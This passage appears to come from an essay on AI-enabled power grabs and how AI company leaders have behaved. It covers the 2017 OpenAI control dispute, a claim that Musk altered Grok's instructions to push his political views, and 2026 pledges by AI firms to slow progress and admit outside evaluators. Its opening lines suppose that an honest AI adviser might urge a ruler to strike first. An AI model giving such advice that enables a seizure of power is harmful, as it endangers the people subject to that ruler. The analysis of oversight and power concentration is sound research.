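Accurate advice prevents fights that start from mistakes, but it does not make a ruler care about his partners, and it could sometimes cause a betrayal. If whoever strikes first will probably win, an honest adviser may tell the ruler to strike immediately.

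### How today's AI leaders have behaved

In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who would control a planned for-profit company. Elon Musk had written that he would clearly have control at first but that this would change quickly. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed him that the proposed structure could give him absolute control over any human-level AI the company built. They reminded him that they all wanted to avoid an AI dictatorship, which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create. They also asked Sam Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his stated reasons had changed. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a non-profit. He left its board in February 2018, and the emails later became public through his lawsuit against OpenAI.

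These emails show that people building AI worried early on about one partner gaining all the power. They are much weaker evidence of anyone's character. Founders often fight over control of ordinary companies, and someone may want control because he distrusts the alternatives. The dispute ended with one partner leaving, but members of a ruling group may be unable to leave safely.

Davidson gave a more recent example in the 2025 interview with AXRP, saying that Musk was altering the instructions of Grok, his company's chatbot, to make it promote political views he liked. Newspaper owners have long influenced what their papers print in a similar way, and very few have attempted a coup.

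*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement with more than 1,100 signatories from leading AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the statement, but that the signatories disagree about a good deal. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

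On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had set aside years of feuds to endorse the idea. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Musk backed Amodei and repeated his own proposal that competitors review each other's models before release. Hassabis linked the essay to his plan for an industry body that would test models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

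Boston 25 News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* describes what evaluators would get, including offices, access badges and company laptops. It also lists obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, such as competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Donald Trump.

The leaders' earlier racing and their pledges are both poor evidence of whether they are callous or kind. Decent people in a prisoner's dilemma may keep racing if they expect their rivals to race regardless. A selfish executive could welcome a slower race if his competitors slowed down too, especially if he feared an accident or strict regulation. All of these leaders also still answer to courts, investors and employees who can resign, so we can infer little from their conduct about how they would behave without such restraints.

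How the companies keep their pledges will be more informative than the announcements. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that critics called the informal agreement a cartel, and that the companies kept releasing new products in early October. On 7 October, Anthropic made a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, generally available, and OpenAI began to roll out a new ChatGPT interface. Neither launch clearly breaks a promise to slow the most advanced systems. A better test would be an evaluator finding a serious problem in one company's best model just as a rival was about to release its own.
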